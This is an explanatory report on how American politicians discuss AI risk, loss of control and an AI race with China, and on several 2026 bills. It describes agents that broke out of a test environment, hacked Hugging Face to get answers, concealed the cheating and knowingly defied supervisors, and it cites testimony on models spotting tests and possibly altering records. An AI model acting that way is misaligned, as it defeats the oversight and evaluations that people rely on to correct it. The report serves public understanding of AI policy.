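# What politicians say about AI risk, nuclear escalation and an AI race with China, and what their governments do

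## What do politicians mean by "AI risk" and "the AI race"?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally takes human intelligence, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. Most of it learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For about ten years, political leaders have described AI as a danger that governments should contain, and its development as a contest that their own country should win, usually against China.

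The same politician often talks about both AI risk and an AI race. In May 2026, American and Chinese delegations in Beijing were discussing AI "guardrails" to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful systems. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described those talks to CNBC and in the same interview called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Politicians have no settled meaning for either "risk" or "race", and much of the argument depends on which meaning a speaker has in mind.

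### The systems in question

Most of the political talk concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Governments adopted roughly that definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. Which models qualify therefore changes over time. In April 2026, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, gave the Senate Judiciary Committee GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 as examples, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

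The companies at the frontier say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Toner (2026) defined it in that testimony as AI "as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields", and added that the companies' chief executives expect it within two to five years. Superintelligence, which they plan to build next, is AI far more capable than any human. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, which is a different thing.)

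There is no agreed threshold for AGI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), a collection of public statements from both countries, reprints a 2024 passage in which the four senators who led a bipartisan working group on AI acknowledged this. The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described an AGI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", as the trade publication MeriTalk reported. That sounds closer to superintelligence than to Toner's definition. Politicians who disagree about whether AGI is three years away or a fantasy may therefore be picturing different machines. Toner (2024) told senators not to get stuck on the definition. In her view, what matters for policy is that companies are spending billions of dollars on machines that can do a growing share of human tasks,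 and that they seem to be making progress.

### The dangers

Officials put at least six different things under "AI risk":

- Misuse, where people use AI to do harm on purpose. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King warned in 2024 of "foreign adversaries, terrorists, and less sophisticated bad actors", and had biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons in mind.
- Accident, where a system does harm that nobody intended. The governments at Bletchley wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and gave as one reason that nobody fully understands what these models can do.
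- Loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in April 2026 that AI smarter than humans "could operate independently of human control", as Axios reported in *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).
- Military escalation, where AI helps turn a crisis into a war, at worst a nuclear one. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, lists "unintentional military escalation" among the disasters that hurried competition makes likelier, in an essay that Kahl and Mitre titled *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.
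- Social harm, such as lost jobs and lost privacy. China's State Council named both in its national AI plan of 2017.
- Falling behind, where the harm is that a rival gets better AI. Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that the "biggest risk" was China getting ahead, according to an article that Senator Jim Banks's office republished, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

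Falling behind differs from the other risks because the remedy is to build more AI, sooner. A rule that makes a company test a model for six months lowers the chance of an accident but, in Bessent's view, raises the chance of falling behind, which he fears most. So two people can both invoke "AI safety" and want opposite policies. When Sanders invited Chinese scientists to a Capitol Hill event on cooperation in April 2026, Bessent answered that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, Responsible Statecraft reported.

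The lists differ between countries too. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese technical standard that tells companies to watch for models that can deceive people or copy themselves, which American researchers also worry about. The standard also lists text that "violates core Socialist values" as a main security risk. American and Chinese officials could agree to cooperate on "AI security" while meaning rather different things by it.

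### The finish lines

Politicians use "race" just as loosely. At a hearing in January 2026, Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained that everybody now says the country must win the race with China, and asked "what strategies do we have?" That month Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, said the United States was close to losing, by which he meant that China was building more coal-fired power plants. Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, also feared losing, but he meant that the Trump administration was letting China buy certain AI chips. The Barr and Meeks examples come from Mollenkamp, in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*.

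The most dramatic version of the race is a sprint to AGI or superintelligence. In November 2024, the US-China Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The case for a sprint depends on three beliefs, which Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces through Biden-era Washington: AGI is near, it will arrive suddenly, and whoever builds it first will gain an advantage that no rival can undo. People who hold all three will care about a lead of a few months, but they would have much less reason to if they dropped the third.

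The contest for military advantage is separate from the contest to build the best models, because an army gains nothing from a model until it uses it. Kahl and Mitre think the United States could lead in models and still lose the military contest, because its security agencies buy slowly and do not get early access to the newest systems. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thinks even a tiny lead is valuable. He argued in June 2026 that six days with a model that finds software flaws could be enough for a country either to repair its own systems or to attack its rival's.

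Others see the race as a contest for market share, and with it the power to set technical standards. David Sacks, while he was President Trump's AI adviser, gave the clearest test: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The "stack" is everything from the chips to the finished applications. By Sacks's test, selling American chips to a Chinese firm can help America win, while someone racing to build AGI would see the same sale as helping the opponent.

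The last version of the race is about adoption, meaning how widely factories, hospitals, schools and offices use AI. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, most of China's effort goes into adoption, cheaper models and AI in physical products such as cars and robots. The Trump administration wants to win several of these races at once. In the summary of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, officials declared "a race to achieve global dominance" and called for the most powerful models, the most productive use of them at home and the spread of American systems abroad.

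Kahl and Mitre also describe a "race to the bottom", in which each side skimps on safety because it fears the other will, so the race itself increases AI risk.

### Why so much of this comes down to chips

A modern AI model needs data, algorithms (the methods by which it learns) and compute (computing power, mainly from advanced chips in data centres). Data and algorithms are hard to protect. Files are easy to copy, and Toner told senators that a valuable algorithmic secret may be a single sentence, which an employee can remember and take to a new job.

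Chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why that makes compute the easiest input to govern:

- Governments can detect it, because training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in one place, drawing a great deal of electricity.
- They can exclude people from it by refusing to let a buyer have the chips.
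- They can measure it.
- Very few companies make it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC runs most of the world's leading-edge chip production, and it depends on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML.

Governments can control computing power for opposite purposes. A government that fears AI could cap the size of training runs, and one that wants to win can keep chips from its rival, as the United States has tried to do with export controls since 2022. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden official now at the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee that chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up (Chhabra, 2025). He was speaking for a firm that competes with Chinese AI developers, so the claim also serves its commercial interests, but the academic work supports his view that chips and the tools to make them can be controlled.

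Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Control of compute therefore works best before a dangerous model exists. Afterwards someone can copy the model, and even the largest freely downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap drive. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, by somewhere between 3-fold and 60-fold a year on the estimates Barnett collects. A job that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years at the slowest of these rates, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. How useful chip controls will be over the next decade depends heavily on the actual rate.

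Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, doubts that a regulator who found one such site could always prove it belonged to a larger operation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing export controls do not by themselves let officials check where chips end up after a sale, or stop a barred customer from renting the same computing power over the internet. For now, though, most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and Barnett thinks governments could still track it if they acted soon.

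### How the talk began

In 2016 Ted Cruz, then chair of a Senate subcommittee, warned against ceding leadership in AI to "China, Russia and other foreign governments". The fear spread after July 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the plan is more mixed than Americans remember. The plan's drafters called AI "a new focus of international competition", but they also admitted that China lagged in high-end chips and core algorithms, and told officials to minimise risk and keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable".

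Six weeks later Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will become the ruler of the world, as Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. He added that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable" (AIwire's *Putin*, 2017, citing the Associated Press), but people seldom quote that part. A talk to schoolchildren is also weak evidence of what the Russian state intended.

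Governments began to talk about AI as a possible catastrophe in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. On 30 May, leading scientists and company heads signed a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* include Ted Lieu, a sitting member of Congress, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. That November, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed to a declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. They promised to study the risks together and to write policies suited to their own circumstances, but they set no limits on anyone. Lawfare found that statements by the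 G7 group of rich democracies stressed risk in 2023 but by 2024 paired it with the benefits.

### Weighing a politician's words

Giving a speech takes almost no effort. Introducing a bill takes a little more, because its sponsor has to put a wish into legal language, but the bill changes nothing until both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it (or Congress overrides a veto). Most bills fail long before that. Mollenkamp suggests that, with few working days left before the 2026 midterm elections, the arguments behind AI bills might matter more than the bills.

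A recorded vote is stronger evidence, because a member cannot vote both ways. It still helps to check what the vote decided. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require certain AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location. The vote advanced the bill but did not itself impose any requirement on chip makers.

Executive action is the best guide to what an administration wants because it takes effect without Congress, though a later president can reverse it, as Trump did with Biden's main AI order on the first day of his second term. An order may also do less than its announcement implies. In May 2026 Trump put off signing an AI order, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. His explanation suggested there would be no order, but he signed a similar one less than two weeks later. News of the signing might have suggested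 a new regulation, but the order only asked companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release.

It is harder to find out what politicians privately believe. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right, a legislator who wants faster building permits has a reason to mention China whatever he thinks of Chinese AI. Similarly, someone who already wanted to rein in technology companies can use fear of AI to argue for it. Wasil and Durgin gathered only public statements and looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection is good evidence of what particular senators said but very little evidence of how many others agree.

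## What do the politicians who fear losing control of AI say, and what do they propose?

At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told a witness that his testimony made clear that artificial superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". She asked whether a country that lost control of such a system, "including our own", could set loose an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the risks of letting AI do AI research. Much of the hearing was about beating China, but the Republican Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

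Over the next year and a half, some members of Congress turned that fear into bills.

### The argument, step by step

The politicians behind the bills argue, roughly, that the government has to step in because AI is improving very fast and the companies that build it admit they do not fully understand or control it. In these politicians' view, the companies will not stop on their own because each is racing the others.

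In September 2026, Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said it took "just four years" to get from the first ChatGPT to models too powerful to control properly (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). He has since singled out recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI again. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has some evidence that this has begun. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Casar posted "Ban RSI" the next day, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize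 today's AI* (2026). METR's estimate supports Casar's concern about speed better than the four years since ChatGPT do, though it covers only one company and the kind of task that AI does best.

For the second step, Sanders relies on the companies' leaders, who he says admit in public that they only partly understand what they are building and that it is "escaping their control". Executives have a commercial reason to make their products sound powerful, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that some critics regard talk of doom as another form of hype. Marketing explains less well why some employees have endorsed Sanders's ban, since it could send their own managers to prison. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games",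 as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

The evidence that companies are trapped in a race comes largely from their own promises. Meta once said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if a system outgrew their ability to run it safely. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" in similar circumstances. Sanders's office complained in September 2026 that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, which the same office published earlier that year, collected remarks from three company heads. Elon Musk of xAI said he would slow AI down if he could. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies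 were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. These promises and remarks suggest that the companies would like to go slower but will not do it alone, which is what Sanders needs to show. His bill, however, does not include Hassabis's and Amodei's condition that other countries act too.

The last step in the argument, that the danger calls for government action, depends on the assumption that Congress can do better than the companies. Casar thinks it is absurd that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat and the youngest member of Congress, shares the fear but is less sure about the remedy. "I don't have faith in this institution," he said of Congress in April 2026, and he imagined the house being on fire in ten years.

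An older worry, that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives rather than a tool in human hands, does not depend on a race. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has a bill about this possibility. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, the summary on his website, claims that "virtually no research" goes into preventing it. That is an exaggeration, since METR and the large AI companies all work on closely related problems, but they spend far less on them than on making AI more capable.

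### Where the parties differ

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes the House Oversight subcommittee roundtable where Frost was speaking. Anthropic had recently announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected customers, and many members were openly worried. (In May, 35 members of Congress signed a joint letter after the announcement.) Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us, but he still wanted the federal government to fund safety research seriously.

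Sanders could have asked Crane's question. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared instead that an AI model might reach its own conclusion about what was moral and refuse to let American forces kill. In both cases a machine overrides the people in charge, but McGuire's remedy might well be a more obedient weapon, which would also frighten many people who worry about superintelligence. Dave Min, a California Democrat, was describing a social danger when he said "we're going to have a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not think ahead.

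Members differ most clearly in the reasons they give for their bills. Sanders and Casar say that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" are deciding the future of humanity, and that the public should decide it instead. Moran does not attack the companies. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said when he introduced a bill in July 2026 with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and he described human control as a matter of "stewardship". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, made an argument that suits a Republican who wants to win the race. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said. Lieu, who studied computer science, gave a more technical reason. He said that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making payments or running transport systems, and that AI systems that do this can "resist human intervention". These statements are all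 in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

Party is an imperfect guide even so. In September 2026 Sanders appeared at a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to a POLITICO story, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), posted on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Lieu named GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that had gone rogue.

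Later accounts mention more than a thousand agents. The two figures are compatible, because an agent is a running copy of a model with a task and some tools, and a company can run many copies at once. OpenAI had given the agents an assignment as part of a safety exercise, and Axios reported that they hacked Hugging Face to find the answers. They coordinated with one another, tried to hide the cheating, and acknowledged in their messages that they were disobeying their human supervisors. Sanders's office adds that the agents figured out how to get onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

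So the agents were cheating on a test. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they wanted to be free of people or to harm them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, a research group, is worried because the agents knew the break-in was outside their task and went ahead anyway. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) added that the models had received some alignment training, meant to make them follow their developers' intentions, and that their scores on alignment tests had looked reasonable. The people responsible had therefore looked for this kind of problem beforehand and missed it.

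Sanders prefers to quote the agents' messages, such as "We've found other agents!" and "We should obey collective". His office published only three fragments out of tens of thousands, so they are a poor guide to what the whole group was doing. The break-in, the concealment and the two-week delay are much better evidence. The public record is also incomplete. According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI let METR investigate only one of several such incidents, for six days on its premises, although another group of agents had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies.

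### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so they had probably written most of it before they heard about Hugging Face. This may explain why the text fits the incident rather badly, though news reports treated the bill as a response to it.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text for the U.S. House of Representatives, has two main parts. The first is a duty on companies. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of homeland security would have to issue rules that make large developers keep the technical ability to:

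- stop a model from running;
- cut off its users, or suspend particular accounts;
- shut it down entirely.

Companies would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The duty would apply to systems whose training and development used more than $100 million of computing power, at cloud prices, and to firms that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

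The second part is an emergency power. The secretary can order the company to act, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that investigators can study them. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. A company that defies an order risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is nearly fifteen times its daily revenue from the technology.

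An incident is covered if a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system, or does something its developer did not intend that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. An incident is also covered if a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the drafters call a loss-of-control scenario.

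All four count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave under controlled conditions. The drafters sensibly exempted testing, because testers provoke bad behaviour all the time and a company should not have to report each success. But the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A government lawyer could argue that the exemption ended once the agents left the controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the whole exercise was "structured testing", which the bill does not define.

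Lieu's release also cites a case from June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they were so good at hacking. Lieu called this an awkward use of an export law and said his bill dealt with the problem. It is hard to see how, because the secretary may order a shutdown only after an incident, and a model can be dangerous before one occurs. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only where it describes the measures that the secretary should consider requiring companies to prepare.

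Two further limits of the bill matter to people who fear loss of control. The bill covers only companies that make "such technology" available to outsiders, so on a narrow reading it would miss a model that a company uses only internally, for instance to do AI research. Companies also cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

The bill would still have some use. No law currently requires developers to be able to shut down their own models, and a firm that had to rehearse a shutdown would at least find out whether it could do it. In a CNBC interview on 6 August, which his office posted as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said Congress should pass the bill this year because rogue agents were already hacking companies.

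### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence before anybody builds it. They announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The bill has a permanent ban and a temporary pause. Its effect depends heavily on how the sponsors define superintelligence, and the definition seems to have changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If Brockman was right, the sponsors' definition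 covered a product already on sale. The bill they introduced covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A second definition covers any system that could work out how to destroy humanity, or strip it of power, and then do so, regardless of how the system compares with people.

The ban also covers systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. Others include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, to get round restrictions and hack into computers, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. As Reason reads the text,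 one such trait is enough for the ban to apply, and nobody could then develop, possess, fund or deploy the system, even inside a company.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ten thousand chips that each did a quadrillion operations a second would reach that in under twelve days, which makes it a large training run but not an enormous one by current standards. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nobody can say how long the pause would last. Depending on its view of AI, an administration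 could prolong it by leaving posts empty or shorten it by rushing through weak rules.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a developer who ignored signs that a model had a banned trait could be guilty without having intended to build such a model.

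### Would the ban catch existing AI?

Reason, a libertarian magazine that tends to oppose new federal departments, mainly objects that the bill would outlaw today's models if its sponsors describe them correctly. When they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are among the traits the bill lists.

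Deception has the same problem, because models are already capable of it, according to published research cited by Sherman, who shares the sponsors' worries. The phrase "could lead to" is also very easy to meet, because almost any advance in AI could lead to superintelligence if enough others followed.

Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he says he is excited about the "medical breakthroughs" AI might bring. The bill would indeed not pause most software that hospitals and factories use, but his reply doesn't address frontier models, which are what people are arguing about. The sponsors have a better answer in their summary, which gives the new department the job of supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities". This suggests that they expect to find such capabilities in existing systems and would let companies remove them. But a model that writes good software can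 help with AI research more or less automatically, and it is hard to see how anyone would remove one ability and keep the other.

I still think the bill is probably meant in part to cover some current models, since Casar wants Congress to "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". He has also begun to talk about a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. In November he said on a podcast that it would be a priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican support. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed back to the larger bill, where "recursive self-improvement" appears once and isn't defined.

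Some groups that want tougher rules have not backed the ban either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the Kill Switch Act but said of the ban that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Would the ban help China?

Casar acknowledges that people in the technology industry and elsewhere oppose a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The objection is that if an American law stops American companies while Chinese developers carry on, China will build superintelligence first and the world will be no safer.

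His answer, as Roll Call reported it, was that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair argument against self-regulation, but it has nothing to do with China. Sanders comes closer to the point. He has urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, including a ban on superintelligence, and the bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls to stop others from building it. (Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made a related appeal for international agreement on human control in November.)

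The difficulty is that the pause begins when the bill becomes law, while a treaty could take years or never come. Hassabis and Amodei, whom Sanders quotes in support of slowing down, would both want the other countries to agree first. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also starts with diplomacy and has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

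Tokuda's question at the 2025 hearing contains a stronger defence of the ban. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first gains nothing from it, and being ahead of China only means reaching the same accident sooner. This argument works if loss of control is likely. Somebody who thinks American engineers will solve the control problem in time, or who trusts them more than Chinese engineers, will still think a one-sided pause gives China an advantage.

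### Hawley, Blumenthal and testing before release

A year earlier, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a more modest measure, a U.S. Senate bill called the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI, and developers of the largest systems would have to take part before they could deploy them. The department has experience with secret and dangerous technology because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

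Loss of control is only one of the two senators' reasons. In the bill, they also write of "significant risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties" and the labour market. The bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million for each day of a violation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a page on the legislation-tracking site Legisletter.

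Testing before release avoids two weaknesses of the other bills. The government would not have to wait for an incident, as it would under the Kill Switch Act, and Congress would not have to decide in advance which abilities are intolerable. But the tests have to work, and Kokotajlo gave Hawley reasons to doubt that they do when he testified on 30 September 2026 before the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which Hawley chairs.

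Kokotajlo told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, and guessed that there was about a 50% chance of success by the end of 2028. The group that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand agents, and he expected automated research to involve groups hundreds of times larger. People would then resemble a board of directors, relying on explanations that AI had written for them. He also thought it would become harder to notice when something was wrong:

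- Models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, so good behaviour in a test will soon tell us almost nothing about behaviour elsewhere.
- Researchers can learn a lot at present by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but this is becoming less informative.
- Models are getting so good at hacking that they might alter the records of what they have done.

The first point is a serious problem for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because a model could pass the Energy Department's tests and behave differently afterwards. The third point would make the Kill Switch Act less useful, because the secretary cannot respond to an incident nobody has detected. Kokotajlo's forecast for 2028 is a personal guess, and he has spent years warning about this outcome, but the Hugging Face agents' respectable test scores are an example of what he means.

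Kokotajlo asked for two things that none of the three bills fully provides: much more openness about incidents, and a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of their computing power this way. Cutting that share to, say, 10% would slow the race towards automated research and free chips for customers and safety work. It would also be fairly easy to tell whether a company had slowed down. A viewer's comment under Kokotajlo's published remarks suggests that Hawley stressed legal liability for AI companies whose products do harm, and that Kokotajlo thinks liability is necessary but not enough.

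### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills has become law. The Senate referred the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to its commerce committee on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley introduced it, and Legisletter lists no action since. Only one of the committee's 28 members has cosponsored it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) pointed out that when Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act, Congress had no agreed federal framework for AI that the bill could have joined. The Associated Press considered the superintelligence ban unlikely to pass from the start. All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

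Sanders made his case again on the Senate floor on 1 December, calling AI a "national emergency". He said recent outages that disrupted banks, air travel and email might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns". The administration denied that the outages were major coordinated cyberattacks, so they are weak evidence for his argument. He also compared AI companies to a toy maker whose product injures children and a restaurant that makes customers ill, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. In both examples the authorities act after someone has been hurt, whereas Sanders wants to ban a machine that does not yet exist.

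He was more persuasive when he admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced and AI might turn out well, but said "I would rather be safe than sorry." This argument favours a pause, unless falling behind China is the greater danger.

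## What is the argument that the United States must win an AI race with China?

Sanders most fears a machine that nobody can control. The Trump administration, along with senior members of both parties in Congress, puts more weight on the danger that China will have the best AI. No single speech contains their whole case, but hearings, speeches and White House documents supply the pieces:

1. AI will largely decide which countries are strongest, militarily and economically.
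2. A country that gets ahead in AI tends to stay ahead.
3. China is trying to take the lead and would use it badly.
4. Caution at home, especially regulation, costs speed.
5. So the United States must stay ahead, and should avoid rules that slow its companies down.

The first three premises are reasons for the United States to want the lead. The fourth makes them an argument against regulation, and politicians often replace it with another claim.

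### AI and national power

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, makes the military version of the argument. In January 2026 he opened a hearing on "Winning the AI Arms Race against the Chinese Communist Party" by saying that dominance in AI can decide "who sees first, who decides first, and who strikes first". His reason is that armed forces can use AI for nearly everything, from intelligence and cyber operations to autonomous weapons and nuclear modernisation (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). On this view, better AI improves most parts of a military at once, unlike a better missile.

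Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cares at least as much about the economy. At a May 2025 hearing with the heads of several AI companies, he said, "The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st century global order." He expects something like the internet boom of the 1990s, which he credits with record growth in productivity and investment. After the hearing, he told Fox News Digital that the winner would dominate the coming decades "both economically and militarily" (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

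Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, gave Cruz's committee a more careful economic argument. He compared AI to electricity, a "general purpose technology" that changed almost every industry. He said the United States overtook Britain in the 1800s because it used electricity and machine tools more widely than any other country. The countries that gain most from such a technology often did not invent it. If Smith is right, the United States could have the best models and still lose the economic race because its hospitals and factories were slow to use them. Microsoft makes money when hospitals and factories use AI. Smith's testimony is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

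Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, combines the two versions of the argument. He told a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026 that the leading nation will "set the terms of the world's economy" and hold the military high ground, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026).

### Why a lead might last

Being first would matter much less if China could catch up at any time. Mast thinks AI is a "very unique race" because AI helps to improve other AI, so that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". If American labs used their better models to do research 20% faster than Chinese labs, they would add more than two months to their lead every year without spending any more than their rivals. Mast treats this as a reason to hurry. Casar also expects AI to speed up AI research, but he wants to ban the process, which is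 known as recursive self-improvement.

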